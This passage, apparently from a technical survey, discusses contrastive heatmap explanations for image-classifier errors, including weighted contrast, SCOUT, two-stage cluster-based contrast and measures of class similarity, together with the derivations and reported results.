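Their results also suggest how much equal shifts matter in practice. Mean contrast removes whatever all the classes share, so if it leaves the heatmap nearly unchanged, ordinary training probably adds little that they all share. Tampering can add more. When Piland and colleagues fine-tuned networks to produce heatmaps that highlight the edges of the picture, the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet changed by 0.232 on average and the mean-contrast maps by only 0.057, although on ConvNeXt the two changed about equally. In an untampered network, the evidence that hides the cause of an error is more likely to be shared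 by a few similar classes than by all 1000, and mean contrast leaves most of that evidence in. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping similar classes before contrasting them.

Max contrast removes this evidence, but it compares each class only with its strongest rival. The maps for the top two classes are therefore identical except for reversed signs, and they contain nothing about the third class. Wang and Wang show a bird that their network ranked as a groove-billed ani first and a shiny cowbird third. The bird's head supported both classes, but cowbird more strongly. Weighted contrast revealed this, but max contrast could not because cowbird was not the strongest rival.

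### Weighted contrast explains the probability

For gradient methods, a single backward pass from the softmax probability gives the weighted contrast map up to a constant factor, so computing a separate attribution for every class is unnecessary.

Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial F_t} = P_t(1 - P_t), \qquad \frac{\partial P_t}{\partial F_s} = -P_t P_s \quad (s \neq t)$$

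By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the input, or to any internal layer, is

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\,\nabla F_t - P_t \sum_{s \neq t} P_s\, \nabla F_s$$

Since $P_s = (1-P_t)\,\alpha_s$, the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ can be taken out of both terms:

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\nabla F_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla F_s\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. The same result holds for input times gradient, which multiplies every class's gradient by the same input. It also holds for Grad-CAM if the user keeps the negative values, which mark the evidence for the competing classes.

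*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives an equivalent formula and concludes from it that strengthening a feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average change across all classes. In the example, more fur would raise the husky logit but raise the wolf logit faster, and the probability of husky would fall.

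### When the network is nearly certain

As $P_t$ approaches 1, the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ approaches 0, and so does the gradient of the probability. If the husky class had a bias of 5, its probability would rise from 0.831 to 0.9986. The weighted contrast would stay the same, because the weights $\alpha_s$ don't depend on the husky logit, but the gradient of the probability would be about a hundred times smaller.

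The factor rarely matters for a single heatmap, because software usually rescales the colours to the largest value, but it does matter when comparing attributions between pictures or adding up gradients from many inputs. A simple remedy is to explain the log-odds, $\ln\big(P_t/(1-P_t)\big)$, whose gradient is the weighted contrast without the factor. The log-sum-exp version of DiffGradCAM already does this, since its target differs from the log-odds only by a constant. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends log-odds for language models for the same reason, because the gradient of the usual training loss shrinks with $1-p$ as a word's probability $p$ approaches 1, and the gradient of the log-odds does not.

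High confidence causes another problem that rescaling can't fix. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments and added one on bird photographs where the second-ranked class had a probability below 0.1. The top class's probability averaged 0.985. When they kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as supporting the top class, that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability was 0.981. With weighted contrast the share was 0.979, so the contrast made almost no difference to the supporting regions.

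Eriksson and colleagues explain that in such pictures the remaining probability is often spread thinly over many classes. The attributions for these classes largely cancel, so the result is close to the attribution for the top class alone. For a confident error, they suggest contrasting the predicted class directly with the correct one.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) does nearly that. It calculates the loss the network would have if the contrast class $q$ were the correct label, which for a classifier is $-\ln P_q$, and feeds the gradient of this loss into Grad-CAM. By the same derivation as above, the gradient equals $-(1-P_q)$ times the weighted contrast for $q$. If the network gives another class a probability near 1, $P_q$ is close to 0 and the factor is close to −1, so the gradient doesn't vanish and is almost exactly the gradient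 of the predicted class's logit minus that of the contrast class.

Prabhushankar and colleagues asked why a network classified a bird as a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, and their heatmap highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. For a dog that the network classified as a bull mastiff, the contrast with boxer highlighted the snout. Most of the 999 possible contrasts, such as those with golf ball or minibus, just highlighted the dog's face. A contrast with an unrelated class explains little more than an ordinary heatmap. Their evidence is example pictures rather than measurements.

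### Testing weighted contrast

Wang and Wang illustrate the benefit of weighted contrast with a photograph of a seabird. Their network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221, and the Grad-CAM maps for both classes covered the bird. They blurred the pixels with negative values in the albatross map. These pixels should count against albatross, so blurring them should raise its probability.

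Blurring the negative pixels in the albatross map lowered the probability of albatross from 0.221 to 0.013 with ordinary Grad-CAM, but raised it to 0.835 with weighted contrast. Doing the same with the fulmar map raised the probability of fulmar from 0.731 to 0.952 with Grad-CAM and to 0.962 with weighted contrast. The ordinary map was adequate for the leading class but badly misleading for the runner-up, which is the true class in many errors. It is unclear whether this prediction was an error, because Wang and Wang label the bird an albatross but Eriksson and colleagues report that this label is wrong.

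They also ran two larger tests. In one, they used nine networks and changed every pixel of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images very slightly, in the direction that an attribution for the target class marked as favourable. Following the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy more than following the other attributions did. The plain logit gradient raised the target logit without a matching gain in accuracy, presumably because it raised competing logits too.

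The other test used five datasets of similar classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Wang and Wang took pictures whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1, kept only the regions with positive or only those with negative attributions, and blurred or masked the rest. They measured how the top two classes divided their combined probability. The results below show the second-ranked class's share for birds, with Grad-CAM and blurring.

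| What remains of the picture | Wang and Wang: Grad-CAM | Wang and Wang: weighted | Eriksson and colleagues: Grad-CAM | Eriksson and colleagues: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Regions for the class | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Regions against the class | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In Wang and Wang's results, the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marks as counting against the second-ranked class raise that class's share slightly more than the regions it marks as supporting the class. With weighted contrast, both kinds of region have a large effect in the expected direction. The reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues shows the same pattern, even though they trained their own network and blurred equal numbers of pixels for both methods.

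They also confirmed the result with small pixel changes, after correcting two errors in the published description of the test. The limit on each pixel's change had been 0.003, not 0.001, and the formula for enforcing it was wrong. In their version of the test, max contrast also raised the probability and accuracy.

Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Wang and Wang found much more positive than negative area in ordinary heatmaps, while Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite in every picture they show. The cause is uncertain because Wang and Wang don't describe how they drew the maps. The measured effects seem solid, but readers should be careful about drawing conclusions from the size or outline of a coloured region.

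Eriksson and colleagues make a more basic criticism: the tests all judge an attribution by how much it changes the probability, so an attribution computed from the probability should do best almost by construction. They add that computing heatmaps from the probability was already common practice. Their criticism makes the improvement over ordinary Grad-CAM less impressive, but Grad-CAM still fails on the second-ranked class, which is a problem for anyone who uses its map to explain why the classifier didn't choose that class.

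How well the contrast works also depends on the underlying heatmap method. On a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and can combine distant ones from the first layer on, Eriksson and colleagues found that most Grad-CAM maps had no visible connection to the picture, and adding contrast did not fix this. Another method, which follows the transformer's attention from layer to layer, worked better and marked noodles for pad thai and rice for a rice dish.

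### Logits or probabilities?

Wang and Wang conclude that attributions of logits are better at locating objects, while attributions of probabilities are better at separating classes. They also complain that researchers often don't specify which they used. Integrated gradients, for example, was originally meant for probabilities, but PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so popular software applies it to logits.

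Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the better choice depends on the attribution method. They trained networks to predict a chosen class whenever a picture contained a trigger pattern, so they knew which pixels had caused the prediction. Then they replaced the pixels that an attribution ranked highest with the same pixels from the picture without the trigger, and checked whether the network stopped predicting the chosen class and how much of the trigger they had removed.

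Grad-CAM and related methods tended to do better with probabilities, and methods based on integrated gradients did better with logits. Plain gradients gave mixed results, although logits helped them locate the trigger. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew from ten in CIFAR-10 to 1000 in ImageNet.

This weakens the argument for always explaining probabilities, but the benchmark is easier than explaining a mix-up between similar classes. A trigger supports one class and is the sole cause of the prediction, so an attribution method can locate it without separating shared evidence from distinguishing evidence. Weighted contrast should help most when that separation is needed.

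Newer evidence on integrated gradients supports the opposite conclusion. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a variant of the method and compares both outputs on three datasets and three classifiers. Logits gave worse results in all nine combinations. Results were scored by replacing pixels and observing the effect on the network, without a planted cause, so the disagreement may reflect the test as much as the method.

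The husky example shows how integrated gradients can be harder to interpret when applied to a probability. If all activations are zero at the baseline, each class starts with a probability of one third, and flute counts as much as wolf on the first part of the path. Fur gets credit there for lowering the probability of flute. Over the whole path, the attributions for the probability of husky are about 0.05 for fur, 0.05 for ears and 0.40 for the harness. They correctly add up to the rise from 0.333 to 0.831, but fur appears as evidence for husky even though it favours wolf over husky.

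Applying integrated gradients to the margin between husky and wolf avoids this and gives −0.4, 0 and 2.0. For a known pair of classes, the margin is probably the safest target, because it doesn't flatten out when the network is confident and classes such as flute don't affect it. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the margin among internal concepts instead of pixels.

### Multiplying maps instead of subtracting them

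Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, look for regions that are informative about the predicted class and uninformative about the contrast class. They multiply three maps, cell by cell:

$$d = a(\text{prediction}) \cdot \bar{a}(\text{contrast class}) \cdot a(\text{confidence})$$

The first map is an ordinary attribution for the predicted class. The second is the complement of the map for the contrast class. It subtracts each cell from that map's highest value, so it is large where the contrast class has little support. The third is an attribution of a confidence score, such as the highest softmax probability, and marks the regions that make the picture easy to classify. It is usually sharper than the other two. Wang and Vasconcelos added it because the first two maps tend to cover most of the object when the classes are similar.

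A product is large only where all three maps are large, but it does not divide up the margin. Applying the first two factors to the logit contributions in the husky example gives 0 for fur, 1.4 for ears and 4.35 for the harness. This correctly ranks the harness first. Although the ears support husky and wolf equally, they also get a positive value because they support wolf less than the fur does. The product also doesn't show that the fur favoured wolf.

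SCOUT then repeats the calculation on a second picture, from the contrast class, with the two classes reversed. The viewer sees, for example, the part of a cardinal that distinguishes it from a summer tanager, next to the corresponding part of a tanager. This can be clearer than a single heatmap, which marks the cardinal's throat without showing the tanager's.

Wang and Vasconcelos tested SCOUT on photographs of 200 bird species with labeled body parts, checking whether the marked regions fell on parts that differ between the two species being compared. They compared SCOUT with an earlier method that searches exhaustively for matching regions in two pictures. With VGG-16 and a contrast class chosen at random, 84% of SCOUT's regions were correct, compared with 76% for the search. When a weaker network chose the contrast class, which usually made the two species more similar, the figures fell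 to 64% and 56%. SCOUT processed about 27 pictures per second, while the search took almost a minute per picture.

These percentages measure agreement with the differences between bird species, which may not be the differences the network used. Setpal and Liu describe a network trained on waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 41% when the backgrounds were swapped. A faithful explanation of those errors would mark the background, but would be scored as wrong in a test based on body parts.

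Wang and Vasconcelos also used SCOUT to teach people to distinguish two species of warbler. Before the training, all the learners answered "Don't know". Those who then saw ten pairs of birds with the relevant regions highlighted classified 95% of test pictures correctly, compared with 77% for those who saw the whole birds without highlighting and 60% for those who saw randomly highlighted regions. The highlighted regions evidently contained useful differences between the birds, but this is again evidence more about the birds than about the network.

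### Correcting the error and comparing

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) presents a method specifically for misclassified images. The method changes the network's internal features until the network predicts the correct class, then compares the features before and after.

The method starts with the last convolutional layer, whose output is a grid of cells. It estimates how much each cell contributes by weakening the features around it and measuring how far the prediction drops. This step is called saliency partition because it separates each cell's contribution from those of its neighbours. The method then replaces the cell that contributes most with a cell from one of 20 correctly classified pictures. The replacement should resemble the original cell, matter to the prediction in its own picture, and raise the score of the correct class. The process repeats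 until the network predicts the correct class, or stops after 100 replacements.

The explanation consists of two maps. The first marks where the original features are stronger than the final ones, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the cause of the wrong prediction. The second marks where the final features are stronger, and thus what the correct prediction required. When a network misclassified a cactus wren as a roadrunner, for example, the first map marked the head and the second marked the foot.

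The choice between logits and probabilities also matters here. Removing the fur in the husky example lowers the husky logit by 2.0, more than removing any other feature. But it raises the probability of husky slightly, from 0.831 to 0.844, because the wolf logit falls even more. Removing the harness lowers the probability of husky to 0.40. A procedure that ranked features by their effect on the logit would therefore replace the fur first, even though the fur did not cause the misclassification.

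Zhang and colleagues evaluated the maps by restoring pixels to a blurred picture (insertion) or blurring them in the original (deletion), starting with the most important. With a good map, the class score should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. On bird images with a ResNet-50, their method scored 43.0 for insertion, compared with 36.4 for Grad-CAM and 33.8 for SCOUT. For deletion, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 18.6 and SCOUT 13.0. Zhang and colleagues report their own deletion score as 10.27 in one table and 9.27 in another, but either would be the best of the three.

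SCOUT had a better deletion score than this method on dogs with the same network, and another heatmap method had a clearly better insertion score on birds with VGG-16. This method took 5.2 seconds to produce an explanation, and it requires the correct label.

The two maps also differ in how directly they describe the error. The first concerns features that the network found in the misclassified picture, while the second depends on features that Zhang and colleagues brought in from other pictures. The second map shows one change that was enough to correct the prediction, but a different set of 20 pictures might have led to another change. For the cactus wren, the map shows that a more typical foot helped correct the error, but a more typical wing might have helped too.

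## Grouping similar classes before contrasting them

Xie and colleagues use a photograph with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left to show that the choice of contrast class changes what a contrast explains. ResNet-50 gave the photograph these probabilities:

| Class | Probability | Instrument it names |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 0.839 | Right |
| Acoustic guitar | 0.081 | Left |
| Banjo | 0.036 | Left |
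| Violin | 0.021 | Right |
| Electric guitar | 0.008 | Left |

Acoustic guitar, banjo and electric guitar are competing labels for the instrument on the left, while violin competes with cello for the instrument on the right. Contrasting cello with acoustic guitar therefore highlights the whole instrument on the right, which shows where the cello is but not which features identify it as a cello. Contrasting cello with violin leaves out the features they share and highlights the parts that favour cello.

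Max contrast and weighted contrast don't distinguish between these cases. Max contrast would mostly locate the cello because it compares cello with acoustic guitar, the second-ranked class. Weighted contrast would do the same because it gives the guitars and the banjo 78% of the weight and violin only 13%.

Xie and colleagues therefore sort the top classes into groups. Their method, two-stage contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX-2s), first contrasts the groups with each other and then the classes within each group. "Whole-output" means that it explains all the top classes instead of one.

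### Finding confusion clusters

One way to group the classes is to draw a heatmap for each one and put two classes together if their heatmaps overlap enough. Xie and colleagues could not find an overlap threshold that suited every picture.

Xie and colleagues group similar classes using the network's outputs on many other pictures. If a network has trouble telling cellos from violins, both classes will rank high whenever a picture contains either instrument. Cello and guitar will rank high together mainly when a picture contains both instruments, which happens less often. Xie and colleagues describe the object in the picture as a hidden common cause of the two high scores.

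To find these groups, they run the classifier on its training images and record the top classes for each image. They treat each list as a short document whose words are class names, then use hierarchical latent tree analysis, a method for finding topics in collections of text, to find words that tend to occur in the same documents.

The analysis builds a tree with one yes-or-no variable per class at the bottom, which records whether the class appears in a list. Hidden variables above these account for classes appearing together. In the tree for ResNet-50, one hidden variable connects cello and violin, and another connects the two guitars and the banjo. A variable one level up connects these two groups, because they also appear together fairly often. The analysis searches for the tree with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that combines fit to the data with a penalty for extra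 parameters.

The method needs only one tree per classifier. For a new picture, it keeps the part of the tree that contains the top classes and cuts that part at the lowest level of hidden variables. Classes that share one of these variables form a confusion cluster. The instrument photograph has two clusters, {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}.

The result depends on how many top classes the user keeps. In their large evaluation, Xie and colleagues kept the top five, or fewer if a shorter list reached a total probability above 0.95. Cello, acoustic guitar and banjo total 0.956, so this rule would drop violin, the only alternative to cello for the same object. The example works because they kept all five. A fixed number of classes seems safer for explaining errors, since a low-ranked class can be the most informative contrast.

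### Two rounds of subtraction

The first round needs a heatmap for a whole cluster. Xie and colleagues treat the cluster $C$ as a single class with this probability and logit:

$$P_C = \sum_{c \in C} P_c, \qquad F_C = \ln \sum_{c \in C} e^{F_c}$$

The two definitions agree because $e^{F_C}$ is the sum of the exponentials of the cluster's logits, and dividing it by the softmax denominator gives the sum of the cluster's class probabilities. In the instrument photograph, the cello cluster has a probability of 0.860 and the guitar cluster 0.125.

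Let $H$ stand for an ordinary heatmap. The heatmap for a cluster subtracts the map for all the other clusters together and keeps only positive values:

$$\hat H_C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big[H_C - H_{\text{other clusters}}\big]$$

The heatmap for a class $c$ subtracts the map for the other classes in its cluster. A mask, $\mathrm{supp}(\hat H_C)$, then removes everything outside the region that supports the cluster:

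$$\hat H_c = \mathrm{supp}(\hat H_C) \times \mathrm{ReLU}\big[H_c - H_{C \setminus c}\big]$$

If a cluster contains only one class, the method skips the second subtraction and keeps that class's ordinary heatmap within the cluster's region. If all the top classes belong to one cluster, it skips the first subtraction. This happens with screwdriver and syringe, where one subtraction is enough to mark the handle for screwdriver and the shaft for syringe.

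In the instrument photograph, the first round separates the left side from the right. On the right, the second round marks the bottom of the body for cello and the middle of the strings for violin. Xie and colleagues find this plausible, because a cello has a large bottom but its strings look much like a violin's. On the left, the second round marks the lower body for acoustic guitar, the bridge for banjo and the strings for electric guitar.

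The second round is closely related to weighted contrast. The gradient of a cluster's logit is an average of its classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\nabla F_C = \sum_{c \in C} \frac{P_c}{P_C}\,\nabla F_c$$

Subtracting the map for the rest of the cluster is therefore much like weighted contrast restricted to the classes in the cluster. The formula also implies that a cluster's heatmap can mostly reflect one class. Cello has 98% of the weight in its cluster, so the map for {cello, violin} is almost the same as the map for cello.

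Subtracting one Grad-CAM map from another can miss some evidence, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero first. Suppose a region has no effect on the cello score but lowers the violin score. It raises cello's lead over violin, but both maps are zero there, so their difference is zero too. Applying Grad-CAM to the difference between the logits would avoid this.

Deciding between two class names for an object usually requires more detail than locating it, so in the second round Xie and colleagues take Grad-CAM maps from an earlier layer, which has a finer grid. RISE masks random parts of the picture and records how the class's probability changes. For this method, they change how much of the picture the masks cover.

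Other heatmap methods can supply the maps. Grad-CAM often works poorly on vision transformers, so Xie and colleagues instead use ViT-CX, which turns the transformer's features into masks and measures how each mask affects the prediction. In their examples, the two-stage maps separate similar classes better than individual ViT-CX maps do.

### Deleting the marked pixels

To test a heatmap that contrasts class $c$ with rival classes $C'$, Xie and colleagues delete pixels in order of importance and track a contrastive score:

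$$s = P_c\,(1 - P_{C'})$$

They delete only pixels whose value is at least half the heatmap's highest. One measure is the area under the curve of $s$ during deletion, which is smaller if the score falls quickly. When they compare heatmaps, they calculate the area over the same number of pixels for each. The other measure is the total fall in $s$ with a penalty for heatmaps that mark more than 5% of the picture:

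$$\frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{\log_2\!\big(1 + \max(m, \tau)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of deleted pixels and $\tau$ is 5% of all pixels. For cello against violin in the instrument photograph, they report these results:

| Heatmap for cello | Pixels deleted | Area (lower is better) | Penalised fall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Grad-CAM map | 12,402 | 0.033 | 0.309 |
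| Cello minus all other top classes | 7,686 | 0.033 | 0.364 |
| Two-stage | 2,377 | 0.023 | 0.505 |

The penalty strongly affects the ranking. If the picture measures 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this network, the actual falls in the cello score, from a starting value of 0.82, were about 0.79 for the separate map, 0.74 for the single subtraction and 0.51 for the two-stage map. The separate map removed nearly all the evidence for cello, but it had to delete a quarter of the picture to do so, while the two-stage map deleted about 5%.

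The score is only weakly contrastive. Violin's probability starts at 0.021, so $1 - P_{C'}$ is already close to 1, and the score mostly follows the probability of cello. Deleting evidence that cello and violin share would also lower the score. The rise in violin's probability as cello's fell is better support for the two-stage map. The margin between the two classes would have measured this shift directly.

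Xie and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images, contrasting each top class with the rest of its cluster. Each cell in the table below gives the area in thousandths, then the penalised fall in hundredths. "Multiplied" refers to SCOUT's approach.

| Network and heatmap method | Separate | Multiplied | One subtraction | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 7.54 / 6.84 | 7.68 / 5.22 | 7.19 / 7.01 | 5.78 / 8.21 |
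| ResNet-50, RISE | 5.18 / 8.19 | 4.96 / 7.01 | 4.65 / 8.35 | 4.08 / 8.97 |
| GoogLeNet, Grad-CAM | 5.93 / 6.56 | 6.12 / 5.05 | 5.37 / 6.59 | 4.47 / 7.64 |
| GoogLeNet, RISE | 3.36 / 7.68 | 3.24 / 6.32 | 3.12 / 7.73 | 2.78 / 8.32 |

The two-stage maps did best in every comparison, with areas 17% to 25% smaller than those of separate maps. More than half of this improvement came from using two subtractions instead of one. Contrasting a class with all the other top classes at once barely changed the penalised fall.

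Some of the advantage comes from the design of the test, which measures how well a heatmap separates a class from its own cluster. Only the two-stage method is designed for that comparison, since the single subtraction also contrasts the class with other objects. The finer maps in the second round may also have helped. The results support grouping for separating similar classes, but they don't show that the latent tree finds better groups than a simpler method would. Xie and colleagues leave other ways of clustering the lists to future work.

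### Matching heatmaps to names

In a user study by Xie and colleagues, people matched heatmaps to the names of two confusable classes, and those shown separate heatmaps did no better than chance. The study also tested two contrastive kinds of heatmap, and all three kinds were based on RISE. Xie and colleagues recruited 60 postgraduate students with experience training vision models and 60 first-year undergraduates without it, and randomly split each group between the three kinds.

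Xie and colleagues drew the class pairs from the latent tree for ResNet-50. They removed unfamiliar and ambiguous classes, then had ten AI researchers nominate and vote on ten pairs, such as ambulance and police van. Participants practised on a pair by guessing which heatmap matched which name and then seeing the answer. Next, they matched heatmaps for new pictures without feedback. Each participant did this for two pairs and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

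| Heatmaps | Accuracy, experienced | Accuracy, inexperienced | Confidence, experienced | Confidence, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 45% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Multiplied | 57% | 51% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage | 83% | 75% | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The difference is large compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which are about ±9 percentage points for the experienced two-stage group and ±12 for the inexperienced one. In one example, the two-stage map for ambulance marks a red cross, but the map for police van doesn't.

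Xie and colleagues told participants to learn how the heatmaps matched the network's predictions, not to rely on what they knew about the objects. Participants could learn this in the practice round, so a consistent difference between the maps was enough for a correct answer, even if it had little to do with the network's reasons. The study used both correct and incorrect predictions, so it doesn't show how much the maps help people understand errors in particular.

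### Applying the method to errors

Xie and colleagues show an image of a padlock for which ResNet-50 did not rank padlock among its top five classes. The five classes it ranked highest had similar probabilities, from 0.130 for necklace down to 0.069 for wall clock, with whistle, magnetic compass and stopwatch in between. The heatmap for wall clock marks two keys that resemble the hands of a clock. Compass and stopwatch form a cluster supported by part of a ring. Within this cluster, the evidence for compass lies where a hanging ring would be, and the evidence for stopwatch where a button would be.

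These maps make the five wrong guesses easier to understand. But the method covers only the top classes, so the maps don't show what evidence for padlock was missing or which other features outweighed it. To explain why the network didn't choose padlock, a user would have to add padlock to the list.

In another photograph, of a couple by a lake, the label is gown and the network chose hoopskirt:

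| Class | Probability | Cluster | What the two-stage map marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoopskirt | 0.54 | Alone | The large skirt |
| Gown | 0.22 | With groom | The woman's body |
| Groom | 0.14 | With gown | The man's face |
| Lakeside | 0.09 | Alone | The side of the lake |

The two-stage maps are much clearer than the separate Grad-CAM maps, which are essentially the same for hoopskirt, gown and groom. But explaining the error requires contrasting hoopskirt with gown, which are competing names for the same dress. The second round never does this because the two classes are in different clusters. Instead, it contrasts gown with groom, which refers to a different person. Gown and groom probably share a cluster because they appear together in wedding photographs. When the true class is known, it is therefore worth contrasting it directly with the predicted class, whatever the clusters are.

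### What makes two classes similar

Unlike cello and violin, gown and groom are similar only because of context, as are computer mouse and computer keyboard. Xie and colleagues note that the mouse and keyboard look nothing alike but share a cluster because they often appear in the same pictures. They treat the pair as one composite object, a mouse with a keyboard, for which the two class names are competing labels.

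Grouping mouse and keyboard works reasonably well for heatmaps. Their separate maps were very similar, and the two-stage maps distinguished them. But the explanation of an error differs from the one for screwdriver and syringe. If a photograph of a desk with both objects is labeled mouse and the network classifies it as keyboard, the network may have recognized both and ranked keyboard first. Street sign and traffic light form a composite object of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet-50 gave a photograph labeled "traffic light" a score of 0.73 for street sign and 0.27 for traffic light. The clusters don't show whether their classes look alike or just appear together, so the user has to check the picture.

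A third kind of similarity is similarity of meaning, which researchers often measure with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. For example, *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) measures it as the inverse of the length of the shortest path between two classes.

By this measure, screwdriver and syringe are far apart, although they are close together in the latent tree because they look alike. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) also compares each class's nearest classes in WordNet with those in the network's outputs. The two lists were similar for Egyptian cat but very different for mushroom and red wine. Football helmet was close to soccer ball in the network's outputs but far from it in WordNet.

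WordNet also has practical drawbacks. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) point out in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* that someone has to match each class name to the right WordNet entry by hand, and that many pairs of classes, especially distant ones, get exactly the same similarity. WordNet is useful for comparing networks because its similarities stay the same for every network, whereas the similarities inside networks differ from model to model. But for explaining one network's error, that network's own similarities are more relevant.

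Measured visual similarity is also a weak guide to which classes a model confuses. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) combined four measures of visual similarity, including the squared difference between images, and found a rank correlation of only 0.21 with how often a model confused the classes. The four measures agreed poorly with one another, so the low correlation may partly reflect how hard visual similarity is to measure.

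*CASE* (2025) takes a more direct approach by counting the network's confusions. It averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target class on held-out images, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. Unlike the latent tree, it relies on a confusion matrix, so it ignores classes that regularly come second.

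Removing a shared direction also differs from subtracting one class from another. In the invented example of the wolf with a harness, removing the wolf direction from the husky weights leaves contributions of about 0.7 for fur, 0.5 for ears and 1.8 for the harness. The harness correctly ranks first, but fur still appears to support husky, even though it reduced husky's lead over wolf.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) sorts explanations by level of detail. A group-level explanation of a husky marks general dog features, a class-level one marks what is specific to huskies, and a contrastive one compares huskies with another class. The paper places the method of Xie and colleagues at the group level, which fits the method's first round, but the second round is contrastive.

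### Similarity in a network's weights

The final layer offers a way to measure similarity without any pictures, because two classes with similar lists of weights respond to the same features. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\frac{W_a \cdot W_b}{\lVert W_a \rVert\,\lVert W_b \rVert}$$

In the example with the harness, the cosine is 0.43 for husky and wolf and −0.65 for husky and flute.

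Filus and colleagues tested whether networks confuse classes with similar weights. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, and built two graphs for each network. One links classes with similar weights, and the other links classes that the network confuses on test images. They kept only the strongest links with a maximum spanning tree, which connects the classes in a group without forming loops.

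They then measured what share of the confusions also appear as similarities in the weights, and what share of the similarities also appear as confusions. A looser version of this measure counts a link as matched if any path in the other graph connects the two classes.

They also calculated a "similarity depth" for each network. For every pair of classes linked by their weights, they found the most specific WordNet category that contains both, and averaged the depths of these categories. The networks mostly scored between 7 and 8, compared with about 8.4 to 9.1 for graphs built from WordNet itself. Networks with greater similarity depth tended to have more overlap between similarities and confusions, especially when overlap was measured as the share of similarities that led to confusions.

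This suggests that the weights can help predict which classes a network will confuse, particularly in networks whose similarities follow WordNet more closely. But the comparison covers only eight networks with different architectures, so it doesn't show that greater depth makes errors more predictable.

Filus and colleagues describe a depth of 7 to 8 as specific, which is debatable. For a golden retriever, level 7 in WordNet is "animal", level 8 is "chordate" and "dog" comes only at level 14. For a garbage truck, level 8 is "wheeled vehicle". An average can also combine very close pairs with unrelated ones. The scores are not much lower than those of the WordNet graphs, but they don't mean that a typical pair is as close as two breeds of dog.

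The unrelated pairs are often more useful for finding the cause of an error. One network's weights linked coral reef with rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs. For each class, Filus and colleagues found the training images whose features best and least matched the other class's weights. The poorest matches were a reef photographed from far away and a fish out of water, so the link probably came from fish and reefs appearing together. The same network linked coral reef with bolete, a mushroom, probably because both grow in clumps.

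Another network linked robin with stage. Filus and colleagues suggest that the training images for the two classes have similar backgrounds and that some instruments resemble the branches on which robins perch. These explanations are guesses based on a few images, but a user can test them, for instance by changing the background of a misclassified robin. If they are right, similarity in the weights, like similarity in the outputs, can come from appearance or context.

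### Regions that fit two classes

A method can also look for the classes that compete in each region, rather than group classes for the whole picture. Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), list regions that are each ambiguous between two classes. For a bird that the network classified as a pelagic cormorant, they show six such regions. The head, for example, fits both Brandt's cormorant and the common raven. The predicted class appears in only three of the six pairs, because a region can be ambiguous between two other species.

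The method multiplies three maps, cell by cell:

$$a(\text{class 1}) \cdot a(\text{class 2}) \cdot a(\text{difficulty})$$

The first two maps are ordinary attribution maps for the two classes. The third is an attribution map for a score of how difficult the image is to classify. The product of the three is large only where the image supports both classes and contributes to the difficulty, and thresholding this product gives a region. SCOUT, by the same researchers, uses almost the same formula to find distinguishing evidence, but it inverts the map for the second class and replaces the difficulty score with a confidence score.

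In the wolf example, multiplying the logit contributions for husky and wolf gives 4.8 for fur, 1.0 for ears and a negative number for the harness. The method would therefore mark the fur as ambiguous. The fur does support both classes, but the product doesn't show that the fur favours wolf or that the harness caused the error.

Wang and Vasconcelos tested whether the regions carry attributes that both classes share. They used the bird photographs on which they later tested SCOUT. These photographs are labeled with 15 body parts and with attributes such as belly colour. For each body part, they compared the distribution of attributes between each pair of species, and they counted the most similar 20% of all these comparisons as truly ambiguous. They evaluated the method on the 100 test pictures hardest to classify.

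Randomly chosen regions had a precision of about 20%, and every version of the method did substantially better. In one example, the leg and belly region of a glaucous gull was ambiguous between California gull and herring gull, since all three species have buff legs and a plain white belly. The bill and forehead were ambiguous between western gull and glaucous gull, which share a hooked bill and a white forehead.

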